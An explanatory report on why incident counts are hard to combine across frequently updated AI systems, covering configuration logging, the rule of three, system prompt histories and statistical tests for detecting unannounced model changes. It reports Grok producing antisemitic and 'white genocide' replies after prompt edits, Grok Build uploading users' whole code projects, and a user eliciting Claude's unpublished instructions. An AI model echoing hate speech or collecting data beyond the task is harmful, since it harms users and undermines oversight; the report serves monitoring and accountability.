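# Combining safety incident data across versions of a frequently updated AI system

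## What changes in a deployed AI system and why incident counts are hard to combine

A deployed AI system is one that people are already using, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or a model built into a bank's customer service. The usual way to measure how often such a system does harm is to divide the number of harmful events by the amount of use. This works well enough if the system stays the same during the count, but developers change most AI systems every few days or weeks. After each change, it is unclear whether earlier incident data still apply to the current version. A company that restarts its count after every change never collects enough use to conclude much, but if it ignores the changes, it may average a dangerous week into a long run of harmless ones.

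### What can change under one name

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, but the model is only one of several parts of the system that shape an answer. Their developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, publish notes on the changes they make, including at least one example for every part.

- Weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. Software developers can request a model from OpenAI under the name chat-latest. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company put a new model behind that name in June, August and October 2026.
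- Further training of an existing model. GPT-4o received five major updates in its first year, each with new training, as the company recounts in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).
- The system prompt, meaning the operator's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's message. On 22 January 2026 OpenAI changed the one that sets the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.
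- Default settings. Twelve days earlier OpenAI had shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking, the slower model of the same family, spends on a problem before it answers.
- Tools and memory. In July 2026 Claude gained the ability to send email and edit files through its Microsoft 365 connector, and three days later Anthropic replaced Claude's daily memory summary with separate entries that Claude updates during conversations (Anthropic's *Release notes* give both dates).
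- Safety filters. Claude Fable 5 hands biology questions that a filter has flagged to a less capable model, Opus 5. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the filter, which cut these handovers by about 85% in the company's tests, as it reports in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).
- Routing, the automatic choice of which model answers. OpenAI used to send conversations that showed acute distress to its reasoning models. In October 2025 OpenAI began to send many of them to GPT-5 Instant instead.
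- Serving software, which runs the model and passes data in and out. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed an error in image encoding that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding pictures.

In all eight cases, the name the user or customer had chosen stayed the same. The GPT-5.2 family went through five dated changes between 10 January and 10 February 2026. When OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time on 10 January, it also lowered the "Extended" setting by mistake, and one of the five changes was the correction on 4 February. A log of planned changes would not have recorded the accidental reduction, which lasted 25 days.

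The way companies name models is part of the problem. An alias is a name that may point to different models over time, while a pinned snapshot is a name meant to always return the same model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned names, and five document a name that customers can pin, but only two publish a list showing which snapshot each alias currently points to. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has used the name deepseek-chat for several successive models since May 2024. Customers cannot pin a snapshot of chat-latest, because the list of snapshots in OpenAI's *Chat Latest* contains only chat-latest itself.

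Pinning fixes the model's weights, but a provider can still change the system's behavior through what Abraham and Bucknall call the "system layer". This layer includes system prompts, filters, search components, tools and routing.

Even together, a model name and a date may not identify the system that produced a response. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reports that a software error degraded a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in August and early September 2025. The remaining requests under the same name were processed normally. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) adds that there were three separate errors, in a service that Anthropic runs on three hardware platforms. User settings can also change which model responds. When a filter flags a message to Claude Opus 5, the conversation switches to another model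 by default, but Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains how users can make it pause instead.

### What there is to count

A configuration is everything that shapes a response at a given moment: model weights, system prompt, settings, tools, filters and serving software. A version is a configuration that someone has given an identifier and a period of use. There are usually more configurations than versions, because a change gets an identifier only if someone notices it.

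An incident is an event in which the system caused harm, contributed to it or came close to doing so. A hazard is a kind of failure whose incidents an analyst counts separately, such as encouraging self-harm or deleting a user's files. Separate counts matter here because most changes affect some hazards but not others. The image-encoding fix, for example, could well change how often a model clicks the wrong button on a screen, but it probably wouldn't affect a typed conversation about suicide.

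Incident counts also depend on reviewers' judgements, which can be wrong. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes a failure from the judgement that one occurred, because a human or automated reviewer may miss real failures and flag acceptable answers. If reviewers catch half of all incidents, a record with no reported incidents is consistent with a true incident rate twice as high as it would be under perfect review.

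Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened. The natural unit varies with the product. Zhao lists responses, conversations, tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and hours of service, and points out that a single task, such as settling a billing dispute, may take several exchanges. Use counts as exposure only if the incident was possible at the time. For example, Claude could not send a user's email through the Microsoft 365 connector before July 2026, so earlier conversations, however many, add no exposure to the hazard of sending a wrong message that way.

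Calculating an incident rate requires a measure of exposure as well as a count, and public records seldom include exposure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses published incident narratives only to classify causes and gives no rates, because the narratives don't include exposure.

Pooling means treating data from several versions as if they came from one. The main difficulty is deciding whether to pool, and it is easiest to see when no incidents have occurred.

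### Too little data or mixed data

Suppose a version has handled n conversations without an incident. Its true rate need not be zero, since a rare failure may simply not have turned up yet. If each conversation independently leads to an incident with probability p, the chance of n clean conversations in a row is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn) when p is small. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a run satisfies e^(−pn) = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives pn ≈ 3, and so

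p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% upper bound on the rate is 3/n, meaning that if the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no incidents would be less than 5%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons and credits it to a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley. Drug safety specialists use it for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. However, 3/n is an upper bound, not an estimate of the rate, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is.

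A chatbot that changes once a week and handles 50,000 conversations a week might go through twenty versions without an incident. Each version judged separately has an upper bound on its incident rate of 3/50,000, or 6 per 100,000 conversations. Pooling the twenty versions gives a million conversations without an incident, which lowers the bound to 3/1,000,000, or 0.3 per 100,000.

Suppose a chatbot's operator has promised to stay below 1 incident per 100,000 conversations. To support that promise, it needs 300,000 conversations without an incident. That takes six weeks of traffic, but no version lasts longer than a week. No version's own record can therefore show that it meets the standard, even if the version is perfectly safe.

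The lower figure obtained by pooling holds for each version only if all the versions have about the same rate for the hazard in question. Without that assumption, the million conversations bound only the average of the twenty rates. An average of 0.3 per 100,000 is compatible with nineteen versions that never fail and one that fails 6 times per 100,000, which is the bound that version's own 50,000 conversations had already given. Pooling then adds no information about the worst version. The twentyfold improvement comes entirely from assuming that the rates are similar, and the incident data alone provide very little evidence for checking this. Any claim about version twenty-one depends on the same assumption, because that version has no incident record when it is released.

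Zhao writes that even for a single version, this type of calculation requires independent uses drawn from the same pattern of demand, a fixed configuration and an accurate judgement of each outcome. If uses depend on one another, for instance because the same few people return every day with the same problem, 2,000 observations may provide far less information than 2,000 independent ones.

The opposite error can appear when incidents do occur. If nineteen of the twenty weeks bring one incident each (2 per 100,000 conversations) and one week brings twenty (40 per 100,000), the pooled record shows 39 incidents in a million conversations, or 3.9 per 100,000. Someone who sees only that figure would conclude that the chatbot is somewhat worse than hoped, when one version had twenty times the incident rate of the others and the others were fine.

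A longer history makes this worse. After a full year of good weeks, the same bad week would raise the running average only from 2 to about 2.7 per 100,000. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) describes the same effect in reliability engineering. When the makers of a redesigned product start from the old product's failure data, the more old data they have, the more slowly their estimate reaches the new product's true failure rate.

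How far to trust evidence from earlier versions depends partly on the assumptions one starts with. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which covers documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use, takes the cautious view that every model update, retraining or new tool may invalidate earlier evidence. Researchers who assess self-driving cars have tried to keep some of it. Work cited in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) counts safe driving from before a software change as evidence about the changed car, on the stated assumption that the change was an improvement. That assumption looks doubtful for language models. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new snapshot of its o4-mini model after less than a week. The company had meant it to improve the length of responses, but its monitoring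 tools detected a rise in flagged content. Most of the practical work is in justifying a middle course, since discarding all earlier evidence seems too strict and keeping all of it too lax.

### Who has which records

The developer has the most information. It can log the configuration behind each response, it knows how much the system is used, and it can read conversations where its privacy rules allow. Even so, Anthropic took until 20 April 2026 to reverse the last of three separate changes behind complaints it had been receiving since early March about Claude Code, its programming assistant (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*). The developer also won't learn of harm that happens after the user closes the window unless somebody reports it.

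A business customer that builds a product on someone else's model knows its own instructions, tools, traffic and complaints. Some of the provider's changes don't affect it. For example, Anthropic's system prompt updates for its consumer apps do not apply to customers who connect their own software, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. Changes to the provider's filters and serving software can still affect the customer, who may learn of them late. OpenAI announced the image-encoding fix three days after releasing the two affected models and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. A single customer also sees only its own share of the traffic, so the shortage of data is worst for individual customers.

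Regulators depend heavily on what companies file and publish. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine providers published enough for an outsider to verify that the model in service is the one its safety documents describe. They also note that governance frameworks often impose duties when a change is "material" or "substantial" without clearly defining either word. They add that these frameworks focus on the model itself, although many changes happen in the layers around it. A regulator could therefore receive an accurate incident count and still not know which configurations it covers.

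Outside researchers have the least information. They can send test questions and read published documents, but they lack exposure data and private incident reports, and six of the nine providers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or may discourage it. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) observes that when OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, the model's label never changed, so anyone who had evaluated it days earlier could not know whether the findings still applied. Published system prompts help only partly. The software developer Simon Willison reports a conversation in which Claude described further instructions after the published core prompt, on memory, web search, file creation and other topics. A model's description of its own instructions is weak evidence by itself, but Anthropic confirms that the published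 text applies to some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use unpublished versions.

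## Recording which version produced each response

An incident report often reaches the developer weeks after the conversation, and the developer then has to find out which configuration was running. A list of planned releases is a poor guide because it leaves out accidents such as the one with GPT-5.2's "Extended" setting. A better record combines a configuration identifier, which the software attaches to every response, with a change log that shows when each identifier started and stopped being used and what share of traffic it received.

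### Building the identifier and the log

The program that sends requests to the model can compute the identifier. It passes each layer, such as the text of the system prompt or the list of tools, through a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short string. The same input always gives the same string, and changing even a comma gives a different one. The program then joins these strings in a fixed order and hashes them again to get an identifier for the whole configuration. Nobody has to decide when to assign a new identifier, so even an accidental change gets one, as long as it falls in a layer that the program hashes.

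The record needs to keep each layer's hash alongside the combined one, because two configurations that differ only by a comma have combined hashes that look unrelated. An analyst needs the separate hashes to see that the prompt changed while the model, tools and filters stayed the same. A usable record for one response would contain roughly the following.

| Field | What to store |
|---|---|
| Place and time | Numbers for the response and its conversation, its position in the conversation, the time |
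| Model | The name the user or customer asked for, and the model that actually answered |
| System prompt | A hash of the full instructions, including any blocks added for tools or features |
| Settings | The values in force, such as thinking time, and whether the user or a default chose them |
| Tools and memory | The available tools and their versions, and whether memory was on |
| Filters | The version of each filter, and whether it blocked or redirected the message |
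| Serving | Software build, hardware platform, server and region |
| Test group | Any staged rollout or experiment that included this user |
| App | The version on the user's device, and any switches the developer sets remotely |

Some faults, such as sending a correct request to the wrong server, don't change any hash. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) notes that routing errors of this kind affected up to 16% of requests in the Claude Sonnet 4 episode of August 2025. This is a good reason to record which server produced each response, as well as the software that server was supposed to run.

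The change log needs to include each version's share of traffic because old and new versions usually run at the same time. Suppose a company's chatbot handles 10,000 conversations each working day. The company sends 5% of them to a new version on Monday, then raises the share to 25% on Wednesday and 100% on Friday. By Friday evening the new version has handled 500 + 500 + 2,500 + 2,500 + 10,000 = 16,000 of the week's 50,000 conversations. If it caused eight incidents, its rate is 8/16,000, or 50 per 100,000 conversations. An analyst who knew only that the new version came out on Monday would divide by 50,000 and get 16 per 100,000.

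The log and the identifiers can also be checked against each other, because the log records what engineers meant to do and the identifiers come from what users received. If the log lists a version at 5% of traffic but a count of identifiers gives 12%, either the rollout or the log is wrong.

### Why a model name and a time are not enough

Two of the three changes behind the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 overlapped, so a timestamp alone can't identify the configuration behind a response from that period. From 4 March to 7 April, Anthropic set the program's default reasoning effort to medium instead of high for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made Claude repeatedly lose its earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and it fixed the bug on 10 April. From 16 to 20 April, an instruction to keep responses shorter reduced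 coding quality in those two models and in Opus 4.7. On 1 April, a request to Opus 4.6 might therefore have run at medium effort or at a higher level the user had picked, with its earlier reasoning intact or missing, which makes at least four possible configurations under one model name. Anthropic writes that the combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation".

Experiments made the idle-session bug harder for Anthropic's staff to reproduce. One was an unrelated test on the company's internal servers, and another changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. Anyone trying to reproduce an incident therefore needs to know both the original user's test group and their own.

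Staged rollouts cause similar trouble. When OpenAI (2026) began releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on 9 July, it offered the model only to eligible paid plans, warned that availability might vary during the rollout, and let administrators of some workplace accounts control access. The launch date alone therefore does not show which model a particular user had that week.

Routing can change which model answers from one message to the next. Willison, in *GPT-5*, quotes OpenAI's description of the system at its launch in August 2025. A router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model according to the type and difficulty of the conversation, and smaller versions took over once a user reached a usage limit. The same question asked twice could therefore go to different models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that passed queries on some topics to Claude Opus 4.8, and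 by August 2026 flagged biology questions went to Opus 5. A user who reports harm from "Fable 5" may have been reading a response from Opus 4.8 or Opus 5.

Responses can also vary with region and memory. Since 21 August 2026, OpenAI has let customers choose the processing region for a single request, and an update may not reach every region at the same time. Memory, which gives the model facts from earlier chats, is on by default for Anthropic's individual plans and off by default for its Team and Enterprise plans. Comparing business users with individual users therefore partly compares Claude without memory to Claude with it.

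Each response should carry its own identifier because the version can change during a long conversation. OpenAI's Agents API, a service for building assistants that work through long tasks, has allowed customers to replace the tools in a running session since 30 October 2026. Some of the new tools take effect at the model's next step and others by the next turn. Customers can also raise or lower the reasoning effort of GPT-6 Astra partway through a conversation. Even a per-response identifier doesn't completely separate the versions, since the new version receives the old one's responses as input and may continue its mistakes. To spot such cases, an analyst needs the order of identifiers within the conversation.

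Chishti and colleagues put 25 programming prompts to several Claude models through the web interface, three to five times each, and could record only the visible model name and the time. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspect an unannounced change in the infrastructure. However, responses to some identical prompts also passed on one run and failed on another, and the name and time were not enough to distinguish a change in the system from this ordinary variation.

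### Aliases and pinned snapshots in practice

A business customer can't compute hashes of a provider's layers, so it has to rely mostly on the model name to identify the version, and names can be misleading. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. Anthropic dropped the dates starting with the 4.6 generation, so claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like an alias but is a pinned snapshot, and any updated model gets a new name.

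OpenAI designed chat-latest as an alias. After the model behind it last changed, on 24 November 2026, a customer who had used the alias since July had been through four models and could tell them apart only by date. OpenAI recommends its numbered models for production use, but some of those names are aliases too. For example, gpt-5.6 points to gpt-5.6-sol. Google sorts its Gemini names into stable, preview, latest and experimental. It replaces the model behind a "latest" name with every new release, after two weeks' notice by email. Google says stable models "usually don't change", a weaker promise than Anthropic's.

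Even Anthropic's promise covers only part of the configuration. The company says three things may change while the weights stay fixed: the request router, the safety classifiers (filters) and the sampling logic, which picks each word from the probabilities the model computes. It tells customers that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause when a previously stable model starts to behave differently.

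Some providers also add instructions that the customer never sees. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's developer interface and got the correct date, which he had not supplied. When he added his own system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the date in French, so his instructions had not replaced the hidden ones. xAI likewise places its own text before customers' requests to its Grok models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). If a provider edits this hidden text, the customer's log does not record the change.

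Pinning still helps, because it gives a customer a longer run of data on the same weights, until the provider withdraws the model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* confirms that the company regularly retires older models, though it gives notice first. Once a model is withdrawn, the customer can no longer use it to replay the incidents it caused. Customers have also had no practical way to verify that a pinned name keeps returning the same model, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), who propose a statistical test for this in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*.

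### System prompts and the Grok incidents

A system prompt is ordinary text that an employee can change in minutes without retraining the model, but the effects can be large. The instruction that made Claude Code perform worse in April 2026 set a limit of 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, 100 words in a final answer. It passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one test only after it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. It now runs such tests for every change to Claude Code's prompt and has built tools for reviewing and auditing the changes.

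xAI learned the same lesson in public. Grok is its chatbot, and one version of it answers posts on the social network X. In February 2025 a change to the prompt shielded Musk and Donald Trump from being named as leading sources of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) recounts. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, by xAI's account in Gizmodo, someone made another unauthorized edit. Users who asked about a baseball player or a picture of a dog then received long answers about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. Whoever made the edit had got around the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

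xAI responded by promising to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could review "every prompt change that we make to Grok", as IT-Online quotes the company. It also announced stricter checks on edits and a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

The next failure came less than two months later, and this time xAI didn't blame a rogue edit. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to other code pulled outdated instructions into the X chatbot's prompt. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours and that Grok produced antisemitic posts. To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see what each contributed. In the result, which Willison (2025) reproduces, xAI blamed three passages. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are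 politically correct", and two told it to match the tone of a post and reply like a human. These passages led Grok to echo hate speech already in a thread.

By then xAI was publishing its prompts, but Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the offending line about political correctness was missing from the published history. xAI was updating the public files by hand, and he urged it to update them automatically whenever a new prompt went live. A private log can have the same weakness if the developer hashes the file in which engineers write the prompt, because that hash will miss text that other code adds later. The hash has to come from the assembled text that the model receives. With such a hash, xAI would have had a new identifier from the first affected response, though it would still have needed ablations to find the harmful lines.

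A complete prompt history would not have explained all of Grok's behavior. After xAI removed the February instructions, Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed milder than before. Tests in April found the same, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects that further training or some other control was responsible, but only a record of the remaining layers could confirm this.

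xAI's publication has not kept up. In mid-July 2025 the company was posting individual prompt changes, one of them to a file with "v8" in its name, as Willison (2025) shows. But on the GitHub page of xAI in September 2026, the last update to the chatbot prompts dated from 18 November 2025, while the company had updated several of its other projects in August and September. xAI released new Grok models during those ten months, so it is hard to believe that the prompts stayed the same. It did publish the prompts of Grok Build, its coding assistant, along with the program's code in July 2026.

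Anthropic has done better. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) describes a page of dated prompts for each model. Haiku 4.5, for example, has one from 15 October 2025 and another from 18 January 2026. The published prompt for Opus 5 mentions the later Fable 5.2, so Anthropic must have edited it after the model's release. Willison copies these pages daily into a public archive that highlights every difference. His automated summary of the move from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 lists the removal of rules against encouraging users to depend on Claude, such as by inviting them to keep talking. Someone counting incidents of emotional dependence would want the date of that change, even though the model changed at the same time. Anthropic has not published the prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork.

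Most companies publish no dated history of their system prompts. Of the eight developers in the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison, only Anthropic and xAI disclosed the system prompts of their main products. The European Union's code of practice for AI asks companies that sign it to include the system prompt in a report on each model, but a single copy doesn't show edits the company makes between reports.

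### How fine the identifier should be

An identifier can also be too specific. Anthropic's published prompt for Fable 5.1 has a placeholder for the current date and time. If the program hashed the prompt with the placeholder filled in, nearly every conversation would have its own identifier. The program should restore the placeholder before hashing and store the date separately. The contents of memory also differ for every user, so the identifier should leave them out. It can still include whether memory was on and which software managed it.

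Beyond such cases, it is usually better to record too much detail than too little. A chatbot with 4 models, 3 system prompts and 5 settings for thinking time has 60 configurations. If it handles 50,000 conversations a week, spread evenly, each configuration gets about 833. By the rule of three, a week without incidents then gives an upper bound on each configuration's incident rate of 3/833, or 360 per 100,000, which is too high to be of much use. Grouping by model and prompt leaves 12 groups with a bound of 72 per 100,000, and grouping by model alone leaves 4 groups with a bound of 24.

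It is still better to record the full configuration than only the model, because an analyst can combine 60 configuration counts into 4 model totals but can't recover the 60 counts from the totals. Suppose twelve incidents occur, all with the third model and the second prompt. Totals by model would make the third model look dangerous with every prompt, and the developer might withdraw it when changing the prompt would have been enough. The right grouping also differs between hazards, so analysts should choose which configurations to combine when they analyze the data.

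### Storage and privacy

Fine-grained identifiers take up little storage. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so if each of the 50,000 weekly conversations contains ten responses, the identifiers fill 16 megabytes a week. Saving a 20,000-character system prompt with every response would take about 10 gigabytes a week, so the developer should save each prompt once and look it up by its hash. Conversations take up more space than identifiers, and they contain the information users would least like a company to keep.

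The developer can therefore keep the two kinds of data for different lengths of time. When privacy rules or a contract require it to delete a conversation, it may still be able to keep the identifier, the date and a note of whether a reviewer found an incident. It can use these records to compute incident rates later, but without the text it can't look for a hazard that nobody had thought of at the time. Hashing personal details is also no substitute for deleting them, because anyone can identify a hashed phone number by hashing every possible number until one matches.

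Grok Build is a severe example of excessive data collection. Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026) reports that version 0.2.93 uploaded users' entire code projects to xAI's cloud storage, including passwords and keys that users had deleted from their current files. In one test, the task needed 192 kilobytes and the program sent 5.1 gigabytes. Turning off the setting that let xAI use the data to improve its models did not stop the uploads. Musk promised to delete all the uploaded data, but outsiders cannot verify the deletion. xAI stopped the uploads with a switch on its servers but left the upload code in the program, so in principle it could resume them without changing the version number on users' computers.

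## Detecting model changes that the provider has not announced

Business customers, auditors and outside researchers usually see only the messages sent to a model and its responses. Providers' changelogs are of limited help. Abraham and Bucknall found that eight of the nine providers publish one, but only two flag changes that affect safety. They also looked at seven companies that host other developers' models. One of these, Replicate, labels each deployment with a hash of its contents, so customers can verify directly that nothing has changed. Customers of the other companies have to infer changes from the responses.

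### Comparing two samples of responses

Responses vary from one run to the next, so a single changed answer does not show that the model has changed. But if a prompt to name a color produces "blue" in 70 of 100 runs in March and 40 of 100 in April, something has probably changed.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) frames the problem as a statistical test. Let P be the distribution of responses from a reference, such as the same interface a month ago, and Q the distribution today. The user draws a sample from each and tests the hypothesis that P = Q. A good test has a low rate of false alarms, which the user sets in advance (often at 5%), and a high chance of detecting a real change, called its power.

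The researchers' own test uses 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia text, and collects about ten replies to each. It then counts the positions where two replies have the same token. If replies from the same sample agree at clearly more positions than replies from different samples, the two samples probably come from different distributions. In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied it to 31 endpoints, each of which is one model as served by one company. All ran Llama models, whose weights Meta lets anyone download, and 11 of the 31 gave responses that didn't match Meta's weights.

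A test's power to detect a change seems to depend heavily on the model and the change. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports power below 20% for detecting quantization in smaller models, and usually close to 5%, which is about what a test that raised alarms at random 5% of the time would achieve. The paper also reports large differences between copies of one model that ran on different serving software, and treats these as false results. That is reasonable for checking whether a company has swapped the model, but for a record of versions, a change of serving software is a real change of configuration.

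### Log probability tracking

The text of a reply contains only a small part of what the model computed. Before producing each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A log probability is the natural logarithm of one of these probabilities, so 0.5 becomes −0.69. Some interfaces return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the reply. If an update moved a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.48, a user would need thousands of replies to notice the change in the text, but the log probability would visibly fall by about 0.04.

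Log probabilities also fluctuate when the model has not changed. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the batch's size can alter the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round each sum, so a different order gives a slightly different result. Successive requests may also run on different hardware. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025, each token's log probability fluctuated around a steady average, so their method, log probability tracking, compares averages.

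1. Send the one-token prompt "x" and request a one-token reply with its log probabilities. Do this N times in each of two periods.
2. Some tokens will be on one response's list and missing from another's. Fill each gap with the lowest log probability in that response, since the missing value can't be higher.
3. Average each token's log probability within each period.
4. For each token, take the absolute difference between its two averages. The mean of these differences over all tokens is the test statistic, S.
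5. Shuffle all 2N responses, split them at random into two groups of N and compute S again. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits in which S is at least as large as the original value.

The last step is a permutation test. Suppose ten responses from Monday and ten from Tuesday list the same three tokens. The tokens' average log probabilities are −0.50, −1.60 and −2.90 on Monday and −0.58, −1.45 and −2.83 on Tuesday. The absolute differences are 0.08, 0.15 and 0.07, and their mean, S, is 0.10. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits of the twenty responses into two groups of ten give an S of at least 0.10, the p-value is 0.003, and ordinary fluctuation is an unlikely explanation.

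The reply to the prompt "x" could reveal an update meant for, say, medical questions, because further training and quantization typically alter all of a model's weights, including those that produce this reply. Longer prompts of up to 33 tokens improved accuracy by only about one percentage point.

To measure accuracy, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). They trained some versions slightly further, added noise to the weights of others and deleted weights from the rest. The table gives each method's AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

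| Method | Requests | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | One prompt, one-token reply | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Small benchmark | 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 prompts, 50-token replies | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs are for one round of requests an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. The first two intervals overlap, so log probability tracking may not be more accurate overall than the benchmark, but it is over 2,000 times cheaper. It is also better at finding small changes, reliably detecting the deletion of about 0.1% of a model's weights, whereas the benchmark needed about 6% and model equality testing 50%. All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of further training that takes less compute. After one training step, LoRA had moved the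 weights about 1/3,000 as much as ordinary training.

### How often interfaces change

Chauvin and colleagues then followed 189 endpoints from ten providers, sending each a request every hour for more than four months. They compared each run of 24 responses with the previous 24. An hourly test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise about 438 false alarms per endpoint per year, so they flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

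This produced 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Monitoring time across all endpoints totaled 42.8 years, so the average was about 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. The strict rule probably missed smaller changes, but most of the 37 are unconfirmed. In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

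Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had three changes in 11.3 years of observation, or 0.27 a year, while the other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 years, or 1.1 a year. Publishing a model's weights therefore does not guarantee that a hosting company serves them unaltered. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes in 6.9 years of observation, but by the rule of three that is compatible with a rate of up to 0.43 a year.

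When a provider openly reuses a name, the model behind it can change more often. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases under the name deepseek-chat in nineteen months, or about one every two months.

Many discussions of unannounced changes go back to *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). The study tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on whether the same 1,000 numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, mainly because the June version classified nearly every number as composite, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. Chishti and colleagues cite another result from the study, a fall in directly executable code from 52% to 10%, as drift "without any version change". They misread the study, which compared two snapshots that OpenAI had dated and offered separately. It is good evidence that updates can have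 large side effects, but not that providers update models without announcing it.

### Interfaces that return only text

Most interfaces don't return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, Chauvin and colleagues got them from 164 of 710 working endpoints (23%). A provider can also make the method more expensive. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring replies of at least 16 tokens from GPT-4.1 models when the request came through OpenRouter, though not on its own interface.

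Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, propose a method that needs only the text. It relies on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. At temperature zero the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always get the same reply. But for some prompts, which the researchers call border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the small fluctuations described above determine which one is picked. Even a slight change to the weights is likely to break the tie, after which the software picks the same token every time.

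To find border inputs, the user sends many one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. The user then collects 50 reference replies to each of five border inputs, and from then on checks each input with three new replies. Suppose each border input has two equally likely replies. An unchanged model will then give three identical replies to one input with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4, so identical replies to a single input are weak evidence of a change. The probability of this happening for all five inputs at once is (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000.

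In tests on altered versions of nine open-weight models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. Log probability tracking costs only $0.14 a year, but it sends one request an hour instead of 15, so the cost per request is about the same.

The researchers found at least one border input on 102 of 131 endpoints (78%). They could not search two others because the model reasons before it answers and the interface hides that reasoning, including its first token. A user has to search again for each model, since border inputs for one model are hardly more likely than other prompts to work on another.

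In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. That is 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, almost three times the earlier rate, but the endpoints, dates and alarm rule all differed, and 23 days is short. At least one of the eight changes was public. Together AI's changelog records that on 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. An alarm can also lead customers to an announcement they missed.

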